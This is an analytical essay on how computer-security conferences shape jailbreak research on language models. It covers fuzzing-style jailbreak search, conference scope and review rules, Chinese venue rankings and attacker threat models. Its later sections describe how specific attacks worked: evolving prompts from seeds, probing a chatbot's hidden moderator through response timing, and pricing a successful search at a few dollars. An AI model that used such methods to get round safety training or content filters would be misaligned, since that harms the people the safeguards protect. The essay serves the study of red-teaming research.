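# Security-conference norms and language-model jailbreak research

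## Jailbreaks, fuzzing and where the research is published

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware. People have written jailbreaks by hand since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers soon began to automate the search. Some automated methods borrow from fuzzing, which finds software bugs by running a program on enormous numbers of odd inputs. Many papers on these methods, a number of them by software-security groups in China, appeared at four computer-security conferences rather than at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences where most language-model research appears. The security conferences have their own expectations about how authors should describe an attacker, share code, weigh harms and warn the company whose product has the flaw. It is not obvious that these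 expectations improved the jailbreak research published there.

### The vocabulary of an attack

The vendor is the company that develops or hosts the model under attack. Researchers who attack a vendor's product usually have only black-box access, which means they can send text and read the reply, as any customer can, but cannot see the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. White-box access includes the weights, and anyone can have it for models whose developers release them for download. If a model exists only on the vendor's servers, outsiders cannot directly attack it with a method that needs the weights, though a prompt found by attacking one model sometimes works on another.

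A vendor can also update a hosted model without changing its public name, so a published result describes only the version tested and may not hold a month later.

A judge decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule (such as a search for stock phrases of refusal) or another language model. Papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which the judge found that the attack worked. The choice between attempts and requests can change the figure a great deal. Suppose a researcher makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, and exactly one attempt works for 50 of the requests and none for the rest. The success rate is 5% by attempt (50 out of 1,000) and 50% by request (50 out of 100). Both figures are correct, so a reader can't meaningfully compare rates from two papers without checking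 which denominator each one uses.

The judge's errors also change the reported success rate. If an attack works in 10% of attempts, and the judge recognises all of those successes but also counts one in ten failures as a success, the reported rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%.

### How fuzzing carries over to language models

Fuzzing got its name from Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, whose students in the late 1980s fed streams of random characters to standard Unix programs. Miller and two colleagues reported in 1990 that they could crash between a quarter and a third of the programs on every version of Unix they tried.

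Modern fuzzers use the results of earlier runs to guide later ones. The tester supplies seeds, a starting collection of ordinary inputs (for an image viewer, some image files). The fuzzer picks a seed, mutates it, perhaps by flipping a few bits or splicing two files together, and runs the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as evidence of a bug. If the input reaches new code without crashing the program, the fuzzer adds it to the pool of seeds, because a further mutation may get deeper still. The fuzzer repeats this loop, often millions of times.

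Jailbreak fuzzing is an automated search for jailbreaks that repeatedly varies prompts, tests them on a model and keeps those that work. It has the same parts:

| Part of the loop | Software fuzzing | Jailbreak fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Ordinary input files | Existing prompts, often written by people |
| Mutation | Changes to bits or blocks of data | Rewording, usually by another language model |
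| Execution | Run the program | Send the prompt and a harmful request to the model |
| Feedback | Crashes, and new code reached | The judge's verdict on the reply |

The analogy is loosest in the last row. A crash is unambiguous, but whether a jailbreak succeeded is a judgment that can be wrong. Such errors matter more in a search than in a one-off test because a fuzzer keeps whatever the judge approves. If the judge is lenient in some particular way, many rounds of selection will fill the pool with prompts that exploit the leniency. Black-box access also provides no good equivalent of code coverage, the record of which parts of a program an input has reached, so the search has less information to guide it when no prompt has worked yet.

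Fuzzing a language model also differs in practice from fuzzing software. A model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, because vendors' systems usually choose words with some randomness. Every query to a hosted model costs money, while a software fuzzer can often try thousands of inputs a second on one machine. A crash also usually leads programmers to faulty code they can repair. A jailbreak does not, which makes it harder to report to a vendor as an ordinary bug.

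### Two research communities

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers roughly as journals do in other sciences. The four leading security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Researchers who publish there study systems under attack, such as operating systems, networks, cryptographic software and, more recently, machine learning. The USENIX Security call for papers for 2026 lists both fuzzing and jailbreaks as topics.

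The machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) mainly cover how to build and train models and how to understand what they learn. The language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) cover computing with human language. Both groups publish attacks on models, but an attack there tends to count as a finding about the model, whereas a security reviewer would first ask who would carry it out and against whom.

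At all these venues, a program committee of recruited researchers assesses the submissions, and authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names during review. Authors can usually respond to the reviews before the decision. USENIX Security also accepts some papers on the condition that their authors make small changes under a "shepherd", who checks them before publication.

The communities differ most in size. The NDSS Symposium accepted 265 papers for 2026, while NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 in 2025. The biggest AI conferences handle the volume partly by requiring authors to review, according to 金 (2026) in *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. A smaller committee of specialists can probably insist on a field's customs more easily than many thousands of reviewers, some of whom are required to review.

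The public may see the work before any of this review happens. Authors in both communities commonly post a preprint, a version of the paper that no committee has yet approved. USENIX allows authors to do this during review, and to give talks and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public, provided they do not appear to be trying to reveal their identities to reviewers. A committee may therefore be weighing the ethics of publishing an attack that anyone could have read about months earlier. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of open publication as a form of public disclosure, with the benefits and drawbacks that security researchers associate with the term, since both defenders and attackers learn of the problem.

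In their account, security and language processing developed their ethical customs in "separate silos" because the two fields had little contact until recently. They compare much current work on language-model security to "gray hat" hacking, in which outsiders probe a system without its owner's permission but aim to make it safer. Most academic jailbreakers are in that position, since no vendor hired them and they are not accountable to anyone a misused attack would harm.

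### Why security groups took up jailbreaks, and what Chinese rankings reward

The reasons software-security groups moved into jailbreaks from 2023 are mostly inferred. ChatGPT was a famous target that they could test only from the outside, as security researchers often do with commercial software. A group that already knew how to build a fuzzer could reuse the fuzzing loop, and it did not need the computing power to train a large model. The topic has since become routine. For example, one NDSS 2026 paper on jailbreak attack and defence has four authors from Zhejiang University, three from Alibaba (itself a developer of language models) and one from the University of Chicago.

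The volume of Chinese AI research may partly explain the Chinese share of jailbreak papers at security conferences. Chinese submissions to IJCAI 2026, a general AI conference, passed 4,000 and made up more than 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. This volume doesn't explain why researchers submit jailbreak papers to security conferences in particular.

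One possible explanation for where the research is published is the ranking system. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing, publishes a list of recommended international conferences and journals, divided by field and sorted into classes A, B and C. An academic committee maintains the list. CCF's *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录部分期刊、会议更名通知* (2024), a notice about renamed venues, records seven requests for changes, of which the committee approved four.

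According to Leiphone, CCF's classes directly affect promotion and performance reviews at Chinese universities. Peking University's *北京大学智能学科推荐重要期刊和会议列表*, a list of recommended venues for its AI discipline, starts by adopting everything in classes A and B. When a new AI conference opened in Shanghai in July 2026, 金 reported, Tencent, SenseTime, MiniMax and other companies agreed to give its student first authors the same extra credit in hiring that a CCF class A paper earns.

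All four security conferences had class A status before the latest revision. Beijing Jiaotong University's 2025 list of recommended cybersecurity venues, *北京交通大学“网络空间安全”一级学科推荐国际会议和期刊列表*, places them among CCF's class A conferences. If the leading AI conferences ranked lower, that would largely explain why Chinese groups went to security venues.

At least the most prominent AI conferences do not rank lower. The current CCF list is the seventh edition, updated in March 2026. NeverGpDzy hosts a copy on a personal site, titled *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition (Updated March 2026)*. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* and a blog summary, *CCF评级AI方向整理*, both put NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and ACL in class A, and EMNLP, NAACL and IJCAI in class B. The IJCAI ranking matches its recent demotion from class A. NeurIPS, ICML and ACL were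 also in class A in the previous edition, which applied when the first groups working on jailbreak fuzzing chose where to submit.

So a group that cared only about a conference's letter rank could have submitted to either community. The security conferences were no easier to get into. USENIX Security accepted 382 of 2,176 submissions (17.6%) in 2024, according to *中国计算机学会(CCF)推荐学术会议-A(网络与信息安全):USENIX Security 2026*, a Chinese blog's digest of the call for papers. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter.

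University lists may influence where researchers in a given discipline publish, even when the national list ranks the venues equally. Beijing Jiaotong University puts the four security conferences in its top tier, A+, along with class A venues in computer networks and computer architecture. Class A venues from CCF's other fields, including AI, go one tier down. A cybersecurity researcher there would therefore get more credit for a jailbreak paper at NDSS than at NeurIPS. This is one university's list, from November 2025, so it doesn't show how common the arrangement is or whether it was in place in 2023.

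Leiphone goes further and argues that people overrate the influence of CCF's classes in general, since Chinese authors submitted a very large number of papers to IJCAI despite its demotion. This inference is weak because IJCAI's deadline was 19 January 2026, about two months before the new list came out.

A dispute in 2026 may push Chinese authors away from NeurIPS for reasons unrelated to fuzzing or rank. On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation published a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions. Two days later CCF called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and providing academic services to the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS apologised and corrected the policy, explaining that it had mistakenly linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than it had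 to follow. The dispute cannot explain choices authors made from 2023 to 2025.

Software-security researchers most likely sent their jailbreak papers to the conferences where they already published, because reviewers there were familiar with fuzzing and their departments gave full credit for those publications.

### Four norms and two explanations

Those conferences have four norms that are relevant to jailbreak papers. A paper should state its threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Authors should share their artifacts, meaning the code, data, prompts and models behind the results, so that others can check the work. In ethics review, authors explain whom the research could harm and why they went ahead, and the conference can reject a paper if the explanation is poor. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor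 about a flaw before making it public, so that the vendor has a chance to fix it.

It is unclear whether these norms changed the research or the venues attracted people who already worked that way. A careful threat model in a USENIX Security paper is consistent with both explanations. The researchers may have written it because the call for papers demanded one, or they may have been writing threat models since graduate school and would have included one in a NeurIPS paper too.

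Lent and colleagues surveyed 80 peer-reviewed security papers from language-processing venues, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that neither harm minimisation nor coordinated disclosure was widespread. This is decent evidence of a gap on the language-processing side, but the survey has no matching sample from security conferences. Its search terms also covered adversarial, backdoor and data-reconstruction attacks without naming jailbreaks.

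Comparing the same work, or the same people, under different rules would give better evidence. If a preprint doesn't mention the vendor and the conference version reports a disclosure, review may have prompted it, though the authors may also have disclosed in the meantime for other reasons. A group that publishes in both communities offers another comparison, since its training stays the same while the requirements differ. Rule changes also allow comparisons over time. USENIX Security introduced an open-science policy in 2025 and for 2026 began to require artifacts at submission, with an explanation for anything withheld. If jailbreak authors were already sharing their code, the new rule should have made little difference to them.

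## What security conferences accept and how long review takes

Before a jailbreak paper goes to reviewers, the security conference's chairs decide whether it belongs there. If they decide it doesn't, they can desk-reject it, or turn it down without review. Their rules cover subject matter, but probably also affect what kind of jailbreak research gets published.

### Scope rules at the four conferences

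The USENIX instructions for both 2026 and 2027 list jailbreaks among the relevant attacks. In both years the organisers describe the symposium as "a systems security venue" and warn that they will desk-reject machine-learning papers with no relevance to the broader systems-security community. A paper on robustness must involve an adversary who is deliberately trying to affect the system, rather than accidental noise in the data.

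ACM CCS's 2026 *Call for Papers* has the most detailed rules. The chairs want results that generalise, such as "attack patterns that generalize across models", and they rule out papers that present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". Their examples of suitable attacks include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. The list does not mention jailbreaks, but it is only illustrative. Authors must justify their choice of track in a short statement. They cannot change the title or abstract after registering the paper, because the chairs use both to find reviewers.

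At NDSS, a sub-committee screens out papers with a doubtful fit. For 2027, the grounds include a contribution "primarily in another field: AI, ML, etc.", yet the list of topics includes the security of systems that use large language models. It is hard to say where a jailbreak paper falls. A study of why safety training fails on certain requests could easily count as machine learning, while a study of how to jailbreak a commercial chatbot looks more like security, even if the experiments are nearly identical. NDSS seems to allow some room in practice. For 2026 it accepted *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, a title that would also suit ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

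The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has the loosest rule of the four. Its 2027 call requires only a clear application to security or privacy. Some smaller security conferences are stricter. For example, ACM ASIACCS's 2027 *Call for Papers* discourages submissions that focus primarily on machine learning.

### Why the rules might favour fuzzers

USENIX Security and CCS both want authors to address generality in the threat model. This is harder for a researcher who finds, by hand, one wording that gets a popular chatbot to write malware than for one who builds a program to search for such wordings. Both have attacked a real product, so both can claim that their work matters for security. But a single prompt may fail on the next model, and the vendor may block it within a week. The second researcher can rerun the program against several models and report a success rate for each.

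The CCS exclusion of trial and error also hurts the first researcher more, even though a fuzzer works by trial and error too. The fuzzer's authors can specify the seeds, the mutations, the judge and the number of queries, so another group can run the same procedure. Someone who finds a good prompt often can't explain how they found it. Finding 50 more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the result is then a collection of examples.

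Attacking a commercial product helps a paper meet the "systems" requirement, because an attack on a product with millions of customers is plainly a security problem. Fuzzing suits such targets because it needs only black-box access. *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (2024) applies fuzzing to image generators and describes its approach as automated, efficient and black-box.

Giving the program a name probably helps too. When the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepts a paper, the committee classifies its contribution under standard headings, including "Creates a New Tool to Enable Future Science". A named framework fits that heading much better than a prompt does.

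This argument is an inference from the wording of the four calls, none of which includes an explicit preference for automated attacks. *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a blog post by a member of that year's IEEE program committee, supports part of it. The reviewer handled 20 papers, and the committee accepted two. Many reported real, previously unknown vulnerabilities, but most of those were rejected because, in the reviewer's account, they lacked a clear research question, a defined threat model or a rigorous method. A lone jailbreak prompt would probably be rejected for the same reasons. However, the post is about vulnerability papers in general, and one of the two accepted papers also read like a technical write-up. The committee accepted it because the flaws were so serious, and a sufficiently alarming prompt might be accepted for the same reason.

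Other evidence counts against the inference. Conferences without these scope rules also accept papers on automated attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues published *Tree of Attacks*, an automated black-box search for jailbreaks, at NeurIPS 2024. The scope rules therefore can't be the main reason researchers automate, although they may be a reason to present the result as a security tool. Security conferences have also accepted papers about prompts that people wrote by hand. *Do Anything Now*, which Shen, Chen, Backes and colleagues presented at CCS 2024, studies jailbreak prompts circulating online. In one sense it is a collection of examples, but the researchers gathered the prompts systematically and measured how well they worked, which is presumably the distinction the CCS chairs have in mind.

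The first groups to fuzz language models submitted their papers in 2023 and early 2024, but the wording above comes from calls for 2026 and 2027. It cannot have influenced those papers unless earlier calls had similar wording. The chairs may have written it in response to many weak jailbreak submissions, in which case the rules reflect a preference that reviewers already had.

### Two deadlines a year

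All four conferences have two submission cycles a year. USENIX Security had three until 2025, when, according to the USENIX call for that year, the organisers dropped one. The most recent complete calendars for three of the conferences look like this:

| Conference and cycle | Submission | Decision | Weeks to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026, first | 26 August 2025 | 4 December 2025 | 14 |
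| USENIX Security 2026, second | 5 February 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 14 |
| CCS 2026, first | 14 January 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 12 |
| CCS 2026, second | 29 April 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 11 |
| NDSS 2027, summer | 6 May 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 12 |
| NDSS 2027, fall | 19 August 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 11 |

An accepted paper may then wait a long time for its presentation. USENIX Security 2026 was on 12–14 August, almost a year after the first deadline and about six months after the second. The gap was similar at the IEEE symposium, where the first deadline was 5 June 2025 and the event was on 18–20 May 2026, according to the conference listing *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*. The text is often published sooner. Unless the authors ask for an embargo, USENIX posts first-cycle papers online once the final versions are in, which for 2026 meant after 15 January. The IEEE symposium also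 publishes papers soon after acceptance. CCS papers and second-cycle USENIX Security papers officially appear on the first day of the conference.

The machine-learning conferences are no quicker to decide. NeurIPS has one deadline a year, in May, with decisions in September and the meeting in December. For ICLR 2026, authors submitted in September 2025, heard in January and met in April. For the language-processing conferences, authors send papers to ACL Rolling Review, a shared service with several cycles a year, and then commit a reviewed paper to a particular conference. Papers from its January 2026 cycle could appear at ACL in July. All three take six or seven months from submission to meeting, about the same as the second cycle at USENIX Security and much less than the first.

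Rejection causes the longest delays. *Reviewing at S&P 2026* reports that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted 118 of 925 submissions in its first cycle for 2026 and 135 of 1,070 in its second, or about one in eight each time. A rejected paper can't be submitted there again until a year after its original submission date. Even if the text is completely new, the chairs treat a paper as a resubmission if the authors are the same or similar and the intellectual contribution is very similar.

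The other three conferences have milder limits. At USENIX Security and CCS, a paper rejected in the first cycle cannot enter the second cycle of the same year. NDSS has the same restriction, but its reviewers can also ask for a "major revision", which gives authors a list of tasks and a few weeks to complete them. USENIX Security abolished major revisions for 2026, so reviewers there can no longer keep a promising but incomplete jailbreak paper under review while its authors run more experiments.

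Authors can still submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and the next deadline often comes soon after the rejection. A paper that USENIX Security rejected on 4 December 2025 could go to CCS on 14 January 2026. If CCS rejected it on 9 April, it could go to NDSS on 6 May. If NDSS rejected it on 29 July, it could return to USENIX Security on 25 August, since USENIX allows authors to resubmit papers rejected in either 2026 cycle for the 2027 conference. If accepted, it would be presented in August 2027, almost two years after the first submission. Machine-learning authors can do much the same, since NeurIPS announced its 2025 decisions about a week before the ICLR 2026 deadline. In ACL Rolling Review, they can revise a paper and submit it to a later cycle, where the earlier reviews remain available.

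### One fuzzer's eleven months

A jailbreak paper can become outdated before its peer-reviewed version appears, even when review goes well. Jiahao Yu, Xingwei Lin, Zheng Yu and Xinyu Xing posted the preprint *GPTFuzzer* in September 2023 and presented the peer-reviewed version, retitled *LLM-Fuzzer*, at USENIX Security in August 2024. The symposium's deadlines were in June 2023, October 2023 and February 2024 (USENIX, 2024), so the preprint came out between the first and the second.

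The preprint's main targets were ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Vicuna. By the time of the presentation:

- OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, with GPT-4o mini. Developers could still pay to use GPT-3.5.
- Meta had released two successors to Llama 2, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July.
- Vicuna, which academics had built on Meta's Llama models, was also a generation behind.

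Anyone could still download Llama 2 and Vicuna and repeat the tests, but the results had become less relevant to the models people were using. *SoK* (2026), a systematic comparison of jailbreak attacks, found that the GPTFuzzer method succeeded on 74.5% of a standard set of harmful requests against an older Mistral model, but on 9% against OpenAI's o1-mini and none against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Submitting to a machine-learning conference would have sped up publication only slightly. ICLR took submissions in late September 2023 and met in May 2024, three months before USENIX Security but after the release of Llama 3. The preprint reached readers far sooner than either conference could have.

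### Reviews that the public can read

The IEEE symposium is unusual among the four because it publishes a short review with each accepted paper. This meta-review, of under 500 words, gives the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and the concerns that remain. The authors see a draft of the meta-review first, and if they fix a problem in the final version of the paper, a shepherd deletes the corresponding concern. They may also publish a reply, with the same word limit.

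The organisers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy introduced meta-reviews in 2024, partly to make reviewers less severe. They had calculated that the old process without major revisions would accept only about 6.5% of papers, a rate they called "simply unacceptable". They hypothesised that reviewers would accept more papers with flaws if the public could read about those flaws.

ICLR is much more open. It publishes reviews, authors' replies and decisions, even for rejected papers, but keeps the reviewers anonymous. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors choose whether to release the reviews of rejected ones. An outsider could read hundreds of ICLR reviews of jailbreak papers and count how often reviewers ask about the attacker or the vendor. Nobody outside the committees can do this for the security conferences, where the reviews of rejected papers stay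 confidential. This also makes it hard to test whether scope rules favour fuzzers, because the best evidence would be the papers that the chairs turned away.

The symposium accepted *MetaBreak* (2025), an attack on online chat services, for 2026. In the meta-review, the committee praised its systematic design, its tests on open and proprietary models, and its higher success rates than earlier attacks. The summary mentions gaps in the threat model and the reporting, but the list of concerns does not, possibly because the authors fixed them. The only concern listed is that "Mitigation is minimal", because the authors had done little to examine how easily platforms could patch the flaw, or at what cost.

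The symposium accepted *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) for 2027. The committee's reasons included an evaluation on six commercial models, a check by human judges and the attack's need for only black-box access. Its concern was a thin discussion of limitations and future work. It noted that the attack might be weaker against stronger models with defences, and suggested more engineering effort to strengthen the attack. In their reply, the authors accepted the criticism and pointed out that the attack needs developer-level access and cannot be used directly in an ordinary chat window. They added that their proposed defence substantially helped only three of the six models.

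Both papers present a named framework and test it on commercial systems, as we would expect from the argument about scope rules. Neither presents a fuzzer, though, and the committee may have rejected jailbreak papers with the same strengths. The meta-review of *SoK* lists no concerns, but the reviewers may have had some that the shepherd deleted after the authors made changes.

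## How jailbreak fuzzing papers describe the attacker

A threat model describes the attacker, and it is useful only if it rules out some attacks. For example, if the attacker is a customer with one ordinary account, the threat model rules out attacks that need the model's weights, however well they work in the laboratory.

Jailbreak papers usually also include a task description and a benchmark setting, both of which are easy to mistake for a threat model. The task description explains that the program takes a harmful request and looks for a prompt that gets the model to answer. The benchmark setting fixes the conditions of a test. *TurboFuzzLLM* (2025), for example, compares two fuzzers on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and allows each fuzzer 4,000 queries to the target model. These precise conditions make the comparison fair, but they don't describe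 an attacker. The query limit would belong in a threat model if someone argued that a real attacker could send 4,000 queries but probably not 40,000.

### What the calls for papers require

For 2026, USENIX tells authors of papers on the security of machine learning to provide a threat model with four elements, and ACM CCS uses the same four in almost the same words:

- **Attacker:** the person or group the authors have in mind.
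- **Threat surfaces:** the parts of the system that are open to attack. Both conferences point out that these include more than the learning algorithm. A chatbot may also have a filter that checks what goes in or comes out.
- **Generality:** whether the attack works beyond one model. CCS suggests showing that it carries over to other model architectures or families.
- **Practicality:** whether anyone could carry out the attack in real conditions.

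Neither conference explicitly asks authors to state the attacker's goal, though it is hard to describe an attacker without doing so. Neither asks how many queries or how much money an attack takes, so authors can call an attack practical without giving either figure.

CCS also says the evaluation "needs to be linked to the threat model", so authors can't describe one attacker and then test another. This condition is probably more demanding than the list itself. CCS also asks for threat models that could occur in practice. Authors who think their paper doesn't need a threat model can argue for an exemption when they justify their choice of track.

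The nearest equivalents at ML and NLP venues are checklists and impact statements. The 2025 NeurIPS checklist includes limitations, computing resources, broader impacts and safeguards on release. ACL Rolling Review asks about limitations and potential risks, ICML asks for an impact statement, and ICLR encourages an ethics statement. An author could complete all of these without identifying an attacker, though reviewers can still ask about one and some authors write a threat model unprompted.

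Since the best-known fuzzing papers predate these calls, they show what reviewers accepted by custom, which was looser than the current rules.

### LLM-Fuzzer has two attackers

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has no threat-model section. It presents the program as help for red teams, the people a developer asks to attack its model before anyone else does. The preprint, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), also describes a "malicious user" who wants an answer to a harmful question.

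An attacker on a company's red team can use the model's weights, doesn't get banned, and wants to find many different failures so that the developer can train against them. A malicious user sees only the model's replies and needs one prompt that works.

The fuzzer's design partly suits both a malicious user and a vendor's red team. It has only black-box access, which Yu and colleagues justify by saying that nobody can see inside the model in real-world settings. That is true for a malicious user, but a vendor's own red team can look inside. The search method, however, seems built for a red team. A fuzzer that always favours its most successful prompts ends up mutating the descendants of a few of them, so the researchers modified a standard tree-search algorithm to give neglected prompts more chances. This also made the attack stronger. Against Llama 2, the best prompt found with the modified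 algorithm worked on 58% of requests, compared with 50% for the unmodified algorithm and 34% for random seed selection.

In one experiment, the researchers started with 77 prompts written by people and chose 100 harmful requests on which all 77 had failed against both GPT-3.5 and the smallest version of Llama 2. They then ran the fuzzer on one request at a time, much as a malicious user would, stopping at the first success or after 500 queries. On average, it succeeded on 97 of the 100 requests against GPT-3.5 and 90 against Llama 2.

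Another experiment looked for prompts that work on many requests at once. With 50,000 queries per model, the best single prompt worked on 89% of the requests against GPT-3.5. (The researchers describe this as 50,000 mutations, but they tried each new prompt on all 100 requests, so the budget covers only about 500 prompts.)

Finally, they used 150,000 queries to find prompts that worked against three models together, then tested the best five on 12 models that the fuzzer had never queried. For seven of the 12, including an early Claude and Google's PaLM 2, at least one of the five prompts worked on more than 80% of requests. The prompts did worst against Gemini, the newest commercial model in the test. All of these targets had no safety measures beyond those their developers had given them.

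### MasterKey and the moderator

*MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu et al., NDSS 2024) also has no threat-model section and describes its attacker only as a "malicious user", though it describes the target much more carefully.

The researchers first tried 85 known jailbreak prompts on four chatbots. The prompts worked in 21% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and 7% on GPT-4, but in under 1% on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. They suspected that Bard and Bing Chat had some protection besides the model's own training, so they treated each service as two components, a generator that writes the reply and a moderator that can block it.

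The researchers could not see the moderator, so they borrowed a technique from web security, in which an attacker learns about a hidden database from how long it takes to respond. A chatbot that checks the request should refuse almost immediately, while one that checks the finished reply should take as long to refuse as it would to write a reply. The timings suggested that both services checked the text while the model was producing it, partly by looking for keywords.

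For MasterKey, the researchers trained an open model to rewrite jailbreak prompts. The rewritten prompts succeeded in 21.58% of queries on average, compared with 7.33% for the originals. Their success rate was about 44% on GPT-3.5 and about 14% on each of the other three target models. MasterKey is not quite a fuzzer, because most of the trial and selection happens while the rewriting model is being trained, but reviewers and later authors tend to group it with fuzzers.

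This paper's idea of the threat surface changed its experiments. Researchers who tested only downloaded models would not have encountered the moderator and might have reported that the old prompts worked well.

The attacker's resources got less attention. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023 preprint) mentions training its model on a server with eight A100s, which were expensive data-centre chips. Few malicious users have such a server, but one person who did could train the model and share its prompts with others.

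The researchers' measure of success also does not always match what the attacker wants. Deng and colleagues counted a success whenever the chatbot tried to answer a forbidden question, without checking whether the answer was correct. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who wants abusive text, but not for one who wants malware, because code that doesn't run is useless to them. Under the current CCS rule, a reviewer would have good grounds to ask which of these attackers the paper is about.

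### Later fuzzers, and attackers people have observed

In *PAPILLON*, presented at USENIX Security, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) assume a better-defended target. They tested their fuzzer against existing defences as well as bare models and found that it still worked. Promptfoo, a software company, says in its attack catalogue entry *Automated LLM Fuzz Jailbreak* that the fuzzer needs only black-box access, uses a two-stage judge and starts with an empty pool of seeds. The attacker therefore doesn't have to collect known jailbreaks first. The reported success rates were above 90% on GPT-3.5, 80% on GPT-4 and 74% on Gemini Pro, three of the seven targets.

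*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, from the 2025 IEEE symposium, is about image generators, where the attacker's goal is harder to reach. The prompt has to get past the safety filter and still produce the forbidden picture, and a prompt that disguises the request too well will produce something else. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI systems, describes the method as a group of language-model agents that write fluent, natural prompts. Fluency helps against a filter because nonsense strings are easy to block.

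*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) calls its attack "black-box," a term that covers both a programmer who pays by the query and a member of the public with a chat window. The attack requires a developer's account, so only the programmer could carry it out.

*Do Anything Now* (CCS 2024) described attackers by studying the jailbreaks people were already using. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated online between December 2022 and December 2023. They found 131 communities that shared them and 28 accounts that had kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the prompts succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for over 240 days.

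If this is typical, most jailbreakers in 2023 used a web search and a few queries to find and try a prompt that someone else had written, and they had no use for a fuzzer. USENIX lists *LLM-Fuzzer* in the same Security 2024 session on jailbreaking as *Malla*, a study of criminal services built on language models. *Malla* examined 212 of these services and recovered 182 prompts that got around the safeguards of public models. Someone selling such a service is a much more plausible user of a fuzzer, since they can pay for one fuzzing run and use the result many times. None of the fuzzing papers above builds its experiments around such a seller.

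### Comparable attacks from other venues

*AutoDAN*, which Liu, Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2024, also evolves jailbreaks from prompts written by people. It scores each candidate by how likely the target model is to begin a compliant answer. Yu and colleagues point out that this requires white-box access. An attacker without the weights would have to develop prompts on an open model and hope that they transfer to the target. Unlike *LLM-Fuzzer* or *MASTERKEY*, the paper includes a short paragraph labelled "Threat model", but most of that paragraph restates the task in mathematical notation.

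*Tree of Attacks*, the NeurIPS 2024 paper by Mehrotra and colleagues, is closer to the security papers in its assumptions. One language model proposes prompts, and another discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. This reduces the number of queries, which matters only if the attacker has a reason to limit them. The researchers also tested the method on models behind Llama Guard, a separate model that screens text for harmful content. *TurboFuzzLLM* builds directly on GPTFuzzer and appeared in the industry track of NAACL, a language-processing conference.

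The papers disagree most about how many queries an attacker can send:

| Attack | Venue | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Fuzzer, Yu and colleagues | USENIX Security 2024 | Up to 500 per request | 97% of requests, GPT-3.5 |
| MasterKey, Deng and colleagues | NDSS 2024 | 272,000 in the main test, including rival methods | 22% of queries, four chatbots |
| Tree of Attacks, Mehrotra and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 | About 29 per request on average | 90% of requests, GPT-4 |
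| *TurboFuzzLLM* | NAACL 2025 | 4,000 for 200 requests | 98% of requests, GPT-4o |

These rates come from different requests, judges and models, so we can't use the table to tell which attack is best. At ACL, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) complained more generally in *JailbreakRadar* that researchers had studied jailbreaks in isolation, either "with unaligned settings" or against only a few rival methods. Several of the *JailbreakRadar* team had also worked on *Do Anything Now*, so they publish at security conferences as well as language-processing ones like ACL.

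A shared threat model would fix part of the problem. If two papers both assumed that the attacker can send 30 queries per request, their success rates would at least describe the same attacker. The security conferences require each paper to have a threat model, but they don't require papers to use the same one.

This small sample gives little support for the claim that security papers take the attacker's budget more seriously than machine-learning papers do. Saving queries was central to the NeurIPS paper, while Yu and colleagues set a cap of 500 without relating it to what any account allows. But the same USENIX session included an attack designed to work in few queries, so researchers in both communities were concerned with the issue.

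### What a successful search costs

Yu and colleagues report enough detail to price their attack. Against GPT-3.5, a success took about 225 queries and 64,000 tokens (the word fragments by which vendors charge) and cost $0.048, or 75 cents per million tokens.

Suppose an attacker wants answers to all 100 requests:

- The 97 successful searches use 97 × 225 queries, or about 21,800.
- The three failures use 500 each, or 1,500.
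- The total is about 23,300 queries. At $0.048 for every 225, this comes to roughly $5.

The reusable prompt took 50,000 queries to find, which at the same price per query costs about $11, as much as around 220 separate searches. Separate searches are therefore cheaper for a person with a handful of requests, while the reusable prompt is cheaper for a criminal service with thousands of customers. This comparison slightly favors the reusable prompt, because the researchers measured its 89% success rate on the same requests they had used to select it.

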